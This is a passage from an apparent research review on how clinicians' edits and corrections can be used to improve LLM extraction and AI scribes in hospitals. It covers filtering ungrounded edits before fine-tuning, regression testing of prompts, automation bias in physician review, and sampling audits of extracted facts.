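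Jeong and colleagues also undid different shares of the ungrounded edits, and the results are the best evidence that these edits caused the damage. Qwen's accuracy score rose steadily, from 1.94 with none undone to 2.21 with 30%, 2.40 with 50%, 2.72 with 75% and 3.32 with all of them, while agreement hardly changed. Leaving a quarter of the ungrounded edits in place lost almost half of the gain in accuracy, so the filter has to be thorough.

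Fine-tuning on summaries that clinicians had written themselves also reduced factual accuracy in all three models. The problem can therefore arise whenever the person who wrote the training text knew things that are not in the model's input. A hospital that trained extraction software to reproduce its problem lists would run the same risk, because physicians add diagnoses that are not in the note.

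"Largely preserved" accuracy refers to the proportion of claims that are supported, which does not account for the summaries becoming longer. Qwen's averaged 109 words before training, 280 after training on all the edits, and 220 after training on the filtered ones. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, each summary from the filtered model contains about 2.4 times as many unsupported claims as before (twice the length, with 12% unsupported instead of 10%), and each summary from the model trained on all the edits contains about six times as many. The longer summaries also include many more true facts, but a physician checking them will have more errors to find.

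Nurse practitioners also compared the fine-tuned models' summaries with the original model's for 10 admissions. Three of them read each pair without knowing which model wrote which summary, and judged only how well the earlier notes supported each one.

| Fine-tuned on | Better than original | About equal | Worse than original |
|---|---|---|---|
| All edits | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Ungrounded edits undone | 3 | 6 | 1 |
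| Ungrounded and personal edits undone | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The result for unfiltered edits agrees with the automatic scores. Ten admissions are too few to say which of the two filters is better.

### How reliable the filter is

The method depends on GPT-5.5 tagging the edits correctly. Jeong and colleagues compared its tags with experts' judgements:

| Question | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical? | 75% (18 of 24) |
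| Grounded or ungrounded? (edits to Gemma's drafts) | 78% (117 of 150) |
| General or personal? | 52% (13 of 25) |

On the last question, the tagger did about as well as chance. The experts found it difficult too, and all three gave the same answer for only 64% of the edits. Unsurprisingly, then, undoing "personal" edits had mixed effects. For Qwen and Llama, it further improved factual accuracy but reduced agreement with clinicians, probably because many of the removed edits were useful.

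The tags for grounding matter most, and about one in five differed from the clinicians' labels. The filter will have kept some ungrounded edits in the training data and removed some good corrections. It still worked well, but it had an advantage it would not have in a hospital, because GPT-5.5 was tagging edits it had written itself. When Jeong and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, to tag and filter the same edits, Qwen's accuracy score recovered to only 2.85, compared with 3.32 with GPT-5.5. Opus may be worse at this task, or a model may be better at recognising and undoing its own edits, in which case the results with GPT-5.5 are too optimistic.

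### How clinicians edit real drafts

A larger concern is that the simulated edits may not resemble real ones. Yao and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also treated summaries that people had written from scratch as edits of the model's drafts, a shortcut similar to the one used with MIMIC-III. These imitation edits changed about 46% of the words, while physicians' and scribes' real edits changed about 6%. Jeong and colleagues' simulation also made large changes, lengthening Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305.

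Real clinicians seem more likely to shorten a draft. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 sections of notes that Abridge's scribe had drafted at Irvine with the versions that clinicians signed. Clinicians mostly cut and reorganised the drafts. Everyday medical terms fell by 28% and clinical terms by 29%. Only 1.2% of the everyday terms they deleted were replaced with clinical ones, such as "high blood pressure" with "hypertension".

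The comparison is imperfect because a scribe's draft of a clinic visit tends to be wordy, whereas Qwen's hospital summaries were short and left out a lot. Still, if real edits add fewer facts than the simulated ones, training on them unfiltered would probably do less harm than it did in the experiment. The size of the effect in practice is unknown, but Abridge has the real edits and could run the same test on them.

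Word counts can also understate the importance of edits. The Irvine group's other study, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), examined 713 edited passages in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of these, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 26% diagnoses (a passage could fall into several categories). Only 7% involved a switch between everyday and medical terms. Correcting "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID" changes just two words, but it matters more for software that checks doses than deleting a rambling paragraph does.

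A feedback loop needs edits like the one to Keppra, an epilepsy drug. But the researchers did not have the recordings, so they could not tell whether the doctor had mentioned 500 mg during the visit or looked it up afterwards. They also did not check whether the edits were correct. To separate edits supported by the model's input from those that are not, a hospital must keep that input as well as the draft and the final note. For a scribe, this means storing a recording or transcript of a private conversation.

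Some edits are hard to classify even with the recording. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians reworded part of a draft, they added expressions of doubt more often than they removed them. A typical change is from "due to" to "likely due to". Clinicians told Guo and colleagues in interviews that the drafts often made a tentative diagnosis sound definite, so many of these edits correct a real error. Others are partly for legal protection. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus".

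A model trained on such edits may start to hedge about everything, which would matter for any software that reads the finished note. For example, if the model wrote "likely" before a well-established diagnosis, MiADE might label the diagnosis as suspected and not suggest it for the problem list.

Clinicians also edit drafts for billing reasons. A neurosurgeon described making sure that the history showed enough weeks of physical therapy for an insurer to approve an operation. This is legitimate if the patient had the therapy, but a model that learned to add the statement without evidence would contribute to false insurance claims.

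Clinicians also differ in how much they edit. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 clinicians into three groups: 175 edited moderately, 28 removed about eight times as many everyday terms on average, and four left the terms in every section unchanged. Training on everyone's edits together would give the heavy editors' habits a lot of influence and treat the last four clinicians' drafts as perfect.

Hospitals could use the personal edits, instead of discarding them, to adjust the scribe for each clinician. Several of the clinicians interviewed wanted to control the length and content of their drafts. Jeong and colleagues leave this personalization for future work, and it would need a better way to identify personal edits than a tagger that is right about half the time.

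A simpler use of edits is to monitor how much clinicians change the drafts. Jeong and colleagues cite Garcia-Agundez and colleagues (2026), who propose measuring the distance between draft and final note in wording, meaning and clinical content. A sudden increase in that distance after a software update could be a warning. But the amount of editing is a poor guide to how serious the errors were. A clinician who turns a page of prose into bullet points changes a lot of text without correcting any facts. Deleting the "no" from "no chest pain" is a one-word edit, but it reverses the meaning.

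Filtering keeps ungrounded edits from damaging the model, but physicians will still have to type the same kinds of additions into later drafts unless the model is given the missing information. The Irvine clinicians asked for a scribe that could read the patient's existing record, and the edits that the filter removes could help developers decide which data to connect first. If physicians keep adding recent blood results, for instance, developers could supply those results to the model along with the conversation.

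## Turning corrections into prompts and rules

A hospital can also use physicians' corrections without fine-tuning the model. Suppose an LLM reads "03/04/2026" in a London clinic letter as 4 March, and a physician changes it to 3 April. A developer could add an instruction to the prompt ("The day comes before the month") or an example, such as a short letter with the correct date beside it. Alternatively, the model could copy the date as written, and a few lines of code could convert it. An LLM may overlook the instruction or misapply the example. The code would apply the same rule to every date, so it could misread dates in a letter from a Texas hospital that puts the month first.

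According to Karayanni, Awwad and colleagues (2024) in *Keeping Experts in the Loop*, medical experts and prompt engineers usually work together to improve prompts by hand, but there is no clear framework for doing so. Someone has to work out what each correction means before anyone can rewrite the prompt.

### Model mistakes and unclear instructions

Researchers in the kidney cancer programme at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas wanted to turn thousands of free-text pathology reports into a table of tumour types, procedures and laboratory stains. David Hein, the data scientist who led the work, describes it in *Clinical NLP as a Socratic Seminar* (2025). The team sorted the LLM's errors into mistakes by the model and problems with the specification, where the instructions had not defined the right answer.

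Suppose a report describes two tumours of different types in one kidney, and an LLM is prompted for "the tumour type". It gives the type of the larger tumour, and a pathologist changes the answer to the type of the more aggressive one. The model did not misread the report, so adding an instruction to read more carefully would not help. The pathologists have to decide which tumour's type to record, or whether the table needs a row for each.

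The team refined its instructions over multiple rounds of testing. UT Southwestern's *UTSW builds AI-driven system to improve data collection* (2025) gives a final accuracy of 99% for tumour type and 97% for whether the cancer had spread, based on more than 2,200 reports. A further test on more than 3,500 of the hospital's reports gave similar results. These figures describe the finished system, so they don't show how much of its accuracy came from the refinement. The team checked the results against data already in the hospital's records. This takes much less work than labelling thousands of reports, but it is only possible for facts that someone has already recorded.

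### What clinicians struggled to specify

Sorting errors this way takes experts and developers working together. Sivaraman and colleagues built the Libretto tool with seven cancer research teams to let clinical researchers do more of the work themselves. They recorded 28 sessions with nine researchers, most of them physicians, from two American institutions, and analysed the transcripts for recurring themes.

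Libretto's instructions had three parts: a prompt, a description of the fields to fill in, and worked examples. Several of the researchers found the field descriptions and examples confusing or excessive. The group preferred to type a request and let an LLM write all three parts, which sometimes worked immediately. Once, the generated instructions produced over 300 extractions for a single patient, most of them redundant. One researcher edited the prompt by hand, then realised that the field descriptions and examples had not changed. A correction can easily fail in this way because the old instruction remains in another part.

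The researchers also misjudged what would be difficult to extract. One expected the stage of a patient's cancer to be easy, saying "I know where to look." It was among the hardest, because the stage changes over time and different specialists record different versions of it. Finding out why patients had missed a colonoscopy sounds harder but needed almost no refinement, because the LLM could answer in its own words.

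Rewriting prompts could not fix some problems. A researcher may need to compare a biopsy, a scan and a clinician's note to determine when a recurrence happened, but Libretto extracted facts from one passage at a time. Four of the 14 tasks had an unresolved problem at the end of the study, and in three of them the difficulty was combining evidence or reasoning in several steps.

The researchers also wanted a quick way to test their instructions. One checked five patients at a time until the output looked right, then ran 100. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it does not give a publishable accuracy figure. Others wanted to pick out difficult cases, such as a patient whose cancer had progressed from stage 2 to stage 4, but Libretto could not search for them.

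Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the extractions, so their study is better evidence about the clinicians' difficulties than about the model's. They used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write the instructions. A stronger model might have written better ones, but one team trusted only pathology reports for the date of diagnosis and would still have had to say so.

### From corrected answers to programs

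Some corrections recur so regularly that a program can apply them. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested this with a system called FD-SCoPE in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026). The system works on a table of 159 records of cancer drug trials, not on patient records. A clinician might ask which platinum drug each lung cancer trial used, when the table lists only the full combination of drugs. FD-SCoPE selects the trials with a database query, then works out each missing value, using a stored program if one is available and an LLM otherwise.

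An expert who sees a wrong value can correct it. The system turns a set of such corrections into a program as follows:

1. It groups the corrected values by the type of question and the column they came from, and removes repeats.
2. If at least six different values remain, it sets aside 30% of them as a test.
3. An LLM writes a short program that tries to reproduce the others.
4. The system keeps the program if it matches at least 90% of the values in each group. The LLM has up to four attempts.

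With 20 different values, the LLM would work from 14 and the system would hold back 6. The program would have to get at least 13 of the 14 right and all 6 held-back values, because 5 out of 6 is only 83%.

Roy Choudhury and colleagues ran the experiment without clinicians, simulating the corrections by giving the system the reference answers to 299 questions. The system used these answers to produce 24 programs and stored 72 approved queries for selecting trials. The researchers then compared its performance on 1,201 other questions before and after the corrections.

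| Result on the 1,201 questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tables that were entirely correct | 52.6% | 68.5% |
| Questions with every derived value correct | 67.1% | 75.8% |
| Individual derived values that were correct | 84.6% | 92.6% |
| F1 for selecting the right trials | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The programs helped a great deal, but the stored queries did not change which trials the system selected. This limits what the corrections achieved, because a missing trial is harder for a clinician to notice than a wrong label.

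The programs learned rules rather than memorising answers. When Roy Choudhury and colleagues took corrections from only half of the trials, accuracy on the other half still rose from 84.1% to 90.5%. But the improvement was very uneven. F1 on questions about dosing schedules rose from 21.0% to 93.1%, while 20 of the 31 question types changed by less than one percentage point.

For one type of question, F1 fell from 100% to 5.9% after the corrections. These 17 questions were about anti-VEGF drugs, which block the growth of blood vessels, and the system had begun answering them with a program it had learned for a related type of question. The drop took only about 1.3 points off the overall average (17 × 94.1 / 1,201), which still rose by 7.0, so a developer who looked only at the average would have installed the update. Roy Choudhury and colleagues concluded that an expert must approve each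 learned rule.

Real corrections also would not always be right and consistent, as the simulated ones were. If oncologists disagreed about how to classify a drug, the LLM might fail to write any program that passed the 90% test. If they all made the same mistake, a program that reproduced it would pass.

A program that finds "carboplatin" in a list of trial drugs has probably found the right platinum drug, but in a patient's note the same word might refer to a drug that the patient stopped after an allergic reaction or that the oncologist decided against. Such programs seem better suited to the step after extraction, such as assigning a drug to its class once the LLM has established that the patient takes it.

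### Fixing predictable errors with code

Developers can also write such code themselves. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer et al., 2026) converted 300,720 discharge summaries from an American hospital database into structured tables. It used simple rules for regular sections, such as the patient's sex, and LLMs for complicated ones, such as past medical history. Code then checked the output and repaired common mistakes, including malformed dates, impossible values and text where a number should be.

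They found this more reliable than covering the same errors with very specific prompts. Each rule they added to a prompt, however precise, gave the model more to process and made it more likely to apply an exception to a simple case. The problem was worst with reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before answering. Too few rules also caused problems, because the model had no guidance on truly ambiguous cases.

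This is the developers' account of their experience, and they give no figures comparing prompts with code. Three doctors did review samples of the LLM's output in the finished system, and they judged 92.2% to 99.8% of the items correct, depending on the section.

Checks written in code work best for errors that are visible in the output alone, such as a date of 31 February. The mother's diabetes in the invented record would pass every such check, because diabetes is a real diagnosis with a valid code, and only someone who reads the note can tell that it belongs to another person. The prompt therefore needs an instruction about relatives, but probably not one about date formats.

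### How a fix for one field can harm another

An instruction that corrects one field can cause errors in another, because one prompt usually fills many fields. Suppose the hospital adds "Ignore diseases in relatives" to the prompt after the physician's correction. The false diabetes diagnosis disappears from the problem list. But if the same prompt also fills in the family history field, the model may now leave that field blank, and another woman whose mother and sister had breast cancer may not be offered earlier screening.

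*Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* (Murin, 2026) shows how differently a single change can affect the fields. Murin wrote three prompts that asked for the same facts in different words, and ran each with a small and a large version of GPT-5.4 on 1,500 discharge summaries. Seventeen of the fields could be answered "yes", "no" or "not documented". For each field, Murin used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the answers from the three prompts agreed.

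The median kappa was 0.69 with the small model and 0.68 with the large one, but agreement on some individual fields changed much more. Switching to the large model raised agreement on whether the patient had cognitive impairment by 0.42 and lowered agreement on eight of the 17 fields, including acute kidney injury, where it fell by 0.40.

Murin changed the model rather than an instruction. It also measured agreement among three prompts rather than accuracy, and all three can give the same wrong answer. The study therefore doesn't prove that correcting one field damages another. The anti-VEGF questions are more direct evidence of that. Murin does show that a stable average can hide large changes in individual fields.

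Much of the disagreement came from the answer options, with one prompt producing "no" and another "not documented" in 68.6% of disagreements. When Murin merged these two answers, the large model became more consistent than the small one even on kidney injury. If physicians keep correcting "no" to "not documented", changing the form may help more than changing the prompt. The hospital can merge the two answers where the difference is unimportant, but it should keep them separate for a penicillin allergy, because a patient who has denied any allergy is different from one nobody has asked.

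A new model can also undo the benefit of earlier corrections. Switching prompts on the large model changed the extracted main reason for admission on about one note in eight, while switching between the small and large models changed it on nearly half. A prompt that a hospital has refined for a year on one model may therefore produce different results on its replacement. Murin recommends keeping the model version fixed and repeating the checks whenever it changes.

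### Rerunning old cases

The obvious safeguard is to rerun the notes from earlier corrections after every change. Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, did this at an intensive care unit in Galway, Ireland, using models from 2023. Clinicians reviewed a summary of one patient's stay, the developers revised the prompt, and the model wrote the summary again. The developers also regenerated all the earlier summaries to check that the new prompt had not made them worse. They did five rounds, using notes from five stays.

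The finished prompt did poorly on six new stays. The best model scored only 41.5% for including the events that doctors had listed as important, even though clinicians had picked the best of three attempts for each stay. This is probably partly because the new notes were mostly longer than the ones used in development. The developers had also asked for a "concise" summary after clinicians complained about unnecessary detail. That instruction may have led the model to leave out important events, but the study can't show whether it did. Rerunning old cases will reveal such a side effect only if someone checks for omissions as well as errors.

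Five old cases are also too few to test a new prompt. If the prompt spoils 5% of notes, there is a 77% chance that all five will look fine (0.95⁵). With 60 cases, the chance falls to 5% (0.95⁶⁰). The collection should include notes that the software already handles well, because a change can break those.

Rerunning the model costs very little. Schwethelm and colleagues paid €1,894.61 for their whole collection, or about 0.6 cents per summary, so rerunning 1,000 old summaries at that price would cost around €6. The time people spend reading the results is a greater burden. Software can reduce it by showing only the answers that have changed, or by highlighting them, as NLPReViz did with bold type.

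Murin automated part of the process. One of the three prompts often disagreed with the other two, so an LLM rewrote it. The software rejected any version that added, removed or renamed a field or allowed a new answer, then ran the accepted version on the same 150 notes. After two rounds, the targeted disagreements had fallen from 547 to 75. These safeguards check only the output's format, so a prompt that made the model answer "no" to everything could pass them. If the other two prompts shared a mistake, the third would be rewritten to produce the same mistake.

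A prompt also looks more accurate than it is when tested on notes that shaped it. *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, a tutorial on mental health notes, advises developers to test their revisions on separate development notes and never on the final test set. In *A human-LLM collaborative annotation approach for screening articles*, which concerns reports of cancer trials, the developers revised a prompt by studying its errors on one set of articles and also measured its performance on a second set. They stopped when the results were good enough on both, so the second set had influenced the prompt too. Murin used a final set of 150 notes only once, after the rewriting had finished, and agreement was about the same as on the development notes. A hospital that revises its prompts every month can't keep reusing one final set, so it will need newly labelled notes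 for as long as the corrections continue.

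## Whether physicians notice the errors they are asked to catch

A correction can improve a prompt, a rule or a model only if someone notices the error. Hospitals also rely on physicians' attention to protect patients. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI scribes, found that the clearest common safeguard in the documents is the requirement that clinicians verify the text. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, tells doctors to "verify and validate" AI-generated content before it enters the record.

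Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, weakens physician review as a safeguard. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. It was a problem in hospitals before LLMs. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

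An error can survive review because the physician doesn't look, looks and misses it, or notices it and leaves it alone. Suppose the software has put the mother's diabetes from the invented record on a list with nine correct diagnoses. One physician approves the list without reading it. A second reads it but misses the error, because diabetes is common and the entry looks normal. A third suspects a mistake but leaves it, because checking would mean finding the old note and the next patient is waiting. The hospital's log would show an unchanged diagnosis in all three cases. Highlighting doubtful entries might help the second physician but can't help the first, who never opened the list.

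Some indirect evidence suggests that clinicians do not always correct the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of their notes, and 52% considered the errors insignificant or minor. A doctor who thinks an error is minor may not bother to fix it. The survey can't show how many errors the doctors overlooked, because they could only report the ones they saw.

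Studies of AI scribes provide little evidence on whether physicians notice errors, and better evidence comes from related tasks. Yesil (2026), in *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors*, describes a review of 52 scribe studies, few of which formally checked accuracy. *From authoring to editing* points out that human review works only if the reviewer is competent and actually does the review, and argues that the published evidence on scribes addresses neither condition.

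### Emergency discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers randomised 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from the usual template or drafted by an LLM running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. The errors in the drafts were the LLM's own rather than planted by the researchers.

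| Error in the AI draft | Number | Physicians corrected | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added statement without support | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The percentages are rough because there were only 22 errors of each type. The 95% confidence intervals are about 61% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Yesil does not say how many physicians took part. A few careless physicians could account for many of the missed abbreviations, but carelessness alone would not explain why the group caught most of the additions.

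A more likely reason is that an invented statement surprises a physician who has just examined the child, while a wrong expansion replaces something that was in the notes. If a doctor wrote "CP" for cerebral palsy and the model wrote "chest pain", the sentence would still read well. The trial did not test this explanation. If it is right, physicians may be worst at noticing one of the most common mistakes that extraction software makes, since acronyms and words with several meanings caused most of MiADE's false suggestions.

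The physicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they had at least opened most of them, but an edited draft can still contain errors the physician missed. IDEAL-X and the Pittsburgh radiology tool treated anything the user did not change as correct. A tool that did the same here would have learned from 6 corrected abbreviations and 16 wrong ones it treated as correct.

The researchers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, they could have found no serious discrepancies even if up to about 5% of such records contained one.

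### Messages to patients

Biro and colleagues planted errors in a simulation study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary-care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelt a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth described a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

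At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. Seven to nine doctors sent each faulty reply unedited, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Those who edited the reply had looked at the text, so they either overlooked the error or noticed it and let it go. Those who changed nothing may not have read the reply closely, or may have read it and agreed.

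Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. A hospital that asks its clinicians whether the drafts are safe will therefore learn little about the errors they miss. The patients were fictitious, so the doctors may have been less careful than usual, but they had no other patients waiting and their task was to review the messages.

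### Wrong advice in a randomised trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

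The physicians who received the flawed advice scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

Training did not fully protect the physicians from automation bias, although the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped. MiADE's safety case also relied on training to prevent careless review. Automation bias may not explain the whole 14-point difference, because the comparison group received correct advice, which may have raised its scores above what physicians would have managed alone. Checking an extracted fact also differs from making a diagnosis, because the physician can look up the note the fact came from.

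### Whether omissions are harder to notice

Omissions ought to be harder to catch than false statements, because the missing fact is not on the screen to be checked.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This direct comparison does not support the claim that omissions are harder to catch, but these omissions were probably easier to find than most. A patient's message is short, and a doctor who read it could see that the reply ignored an urgent symptom. An allergy missing from a discharge summary might appear only once in a record of several hundred pages.

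Detection rates for omissions were higher in other experiments. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with the source text beside a summary spotted 50.4% of its omissions without help. In another study that *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites, twelve radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of missing words, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. But unlike a missing diagnosis, a missing word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. The tasks are too different to establish whether omissions are harder to notice in ordinary records.

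Researchers also disagree about how common omissions are. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes, cites an earlier audit of five products in which omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. Omissions made up a far smaller share in its own audit, where verification upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Clinical notes repeat information, so a fact missing from one paragraph may appear in another, and reviewers have to decide whether that still counts as an omission.

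### Whether accuracy makes reviewers relax

A physician who checks carefully will often find an error when one draft in four contains one, but may check for weeks and find nothing when only one in 200 does. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their simulation became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. Their experiment did not measure this effect, since every physician saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts.

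*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, at 82.3% and 45.5%, but still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong.

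These results show how strongly a suggestion can influence a specialist, even one who is looking at the image. They don't show that the ten correct suggestions caused the effect, because no group of radiologists began with a less reliable system. A test of this would randomise physicians to drafts with different error rates and compare the share of errors they catch. *Augmentation or erosion?* also raises the concern that LLMs' fluent, confident prose makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly.

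Greater accuracy could still make patients safer even if physicians check less carefully. If 20 of every 100 drafts contain an error and physicians miss 40% of those errors, 8 reach the record. If a better model reduces the number of drafts with an error to 2 and physicians miss 80%, 1.6 reach the record. But the developers would then receive 0.4 corrections per 100 drafts instead of 12, so they would have to look elsewhere for errors to learn from.

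### Highlights, confidence signals and links

Bedi and colleagues built CARE, a tool that shows reviewers possible errors by highlighting sentences in an LLM's summary that seem unsupported and sentences in the source that seem important but are missing from the summary. They set the threshold for highlighting by testing the tool on labelled examples, so that on average it misses no more than a chosen share of the omissions.

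Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews, with highlights in a random half.

| Result | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician found | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that the clinician found or CARE highlighted | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Unsupported sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

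The 79.0% overstates how many omissions clinicians noticed, because it counts every omission that CARE highlighted, even if the clinician ignored it. Clinicians marked only about half of the sentences that CARE had highlighted as missing. Their own detection rose by 9.9 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with or without highlights.

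The highlights do not seem to explain the improvement on unsupported sentences either. Clinicians edited 51% of those CARE had highlighted and 58% of those it had missed. Using the tool took no extra time, but there is no firm evidence that it made the finished summaries better.

False alarms may be part of the reason. Each review contained about 25 highlighted source sentences, but GPT-5 labeled only 17.7% of them as true omissions. It labeled only 15.2% of the clinicians' own choices as true omissions, which suggests that their judgments of what was important enough to include differed from GPT-5's labels. In later tests on long hospital records, CARE had to highlight 62% to 66% of the source sentences to meet its target, so physicians would gain little from the highlighting.

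Confidence signals have stronger support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical confidence rating and a traffic light for each case. The software averaged ratings from three LLMs from different families.

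Physicians given the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the general figure or the traffic light raised the scores, and the abstract doesn't report whether the signals took extra time. The method also depends on the other models not making the same error. If all three read "CP" as chest pain, the physician would see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis, which could be worse than no light.

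A simpler aid is to link every fact in a summary to its source. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* reports that NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, added such links after a study of AI-generated discharge summaries. In that study, residents edited a smaller share of the AI-generated summaries, but the senior doctors who reviewed the notes flagged more inaccuracies in those that began as AI drafts. Because the links were added later, the study can't show whether they improved detection.

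Links from extracted facts to their source text should help physicians confirm a suspected error faster. A physician who doubted a diabetes diagnosis could click on it and see that the line was about the patient's mother. But the physician has to either doubt the fact first or check every fact, and checking 40 facts at five seconds each would take more than three minutes. Links also can't reveal omissions, because a missing fact has no link.

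Hospitals could also plant test errors among the real drafts to keep physicians alert. Biro and colleagues planted errors only to measure detection, so their study doesn't show whether regular tests would improve it. Scoring individual physicians would take many tests, because one who catches 6 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 52%. Physicians would also spend time reading each test, and the software would have to remove any planted errors they missed before the drafts entered patients' records.

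### Errors in notes that physicians write themselves

Physicians also make mistakes when they write without help, as defenders of AI drafts can point out. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays. Reviewers found them similar in quality and liked them equally. The LLM's summaries contained more errors, an average of 2.91 each against 1.82 for the physicians', though the potential for harm was low in both.

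Nobody had corrected the LLM's summaries, so the comparison leaves out the benefit of review. A reviewer would have to remove 37% of the errors to bring the LLM's 2.91 errors per summary down to the physicians' 1.82. The physicians in the children's emergency department corrected 24 of 44 errors, or 55%, which would leave about 1.3 per summary. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' study corrected about 30%, which would leave about 2.0, slightly more than in the physicians' own summaries. These rates come from different tasks and models, so the calculation isn't conclusive, but it shows how much the comparison depends on the share of errors reviewers catch.

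In a South Korean study reported by JUCM, an urgent-care journal, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and also edited LLM drafts. On a scale from 1 to 5, the edited drafts scored 4.38 for correctness, against 4.20 for the physicians' own notes, and 4.23 for completeness, against 4.03. But the physicians had written their own notes on the same cases about an hour before editing, so they knew the cases unusually well. Even so, the drafts were more complete before editing, at 4.34. Yesil (2026), in *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial*, likewise reports that automated drafts did better than the often incomplete summaries of rushed physicians.

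Even if physicians and software made the same number of extraction errors, the two methods would not be equally safe. A tired doctor's mistake usually affects one note, while a model that misreads an abbreviation may repeat the error in every note that contains it. One correction to the software could prevent hundreds of errors, but if physicians keep missing the mistake, later training may reinforce it.

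## Checking extraction across thousands of patient files

Even a physician who catches every error protects only the patients whose records they open. A hospital that runs extraction software over its whole archive also needs to know how many of the extracted facts are wrong, and which ones.

In a hypothetical example, software extracts 20 facts from each of 50,000 patient files. If 2% of these million facts are wrong, the database contains 20,000 errors. Checking all the facts at 10 seconds each would take one person about 2,800 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. To save time, the hospital could check a random sample, check only the facts the software rates as least certain, or have other software check everything.

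### What each method finds

Checking 300 random facts takes 50 minutes. If the reviewer finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the error rate across the million facts is below about 1%, because at a 1% error rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049). That limit still allows up to about 10,000 errors. Lowering it to 0.1% would require checking about 3,000 facts and finding no errors, which would take more than eight hours.

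At the example's true rate of 2%, the reviewer would find about 6 errors in the 300 facts. The 95% confidence interval would run from 0.7% to 4.3%, or from 7,000 to 43,000 errors. The sample shows roughly how many errors there are, but correcting the 6 would still leave 19,994. The sampled facts should also come from many files, because errors in the same file often have the same cause. The sample measures only precision. To estimate how many facts the software missed, someone has to read whole files, and 100 files at 15 minutes each would take 25 hours.

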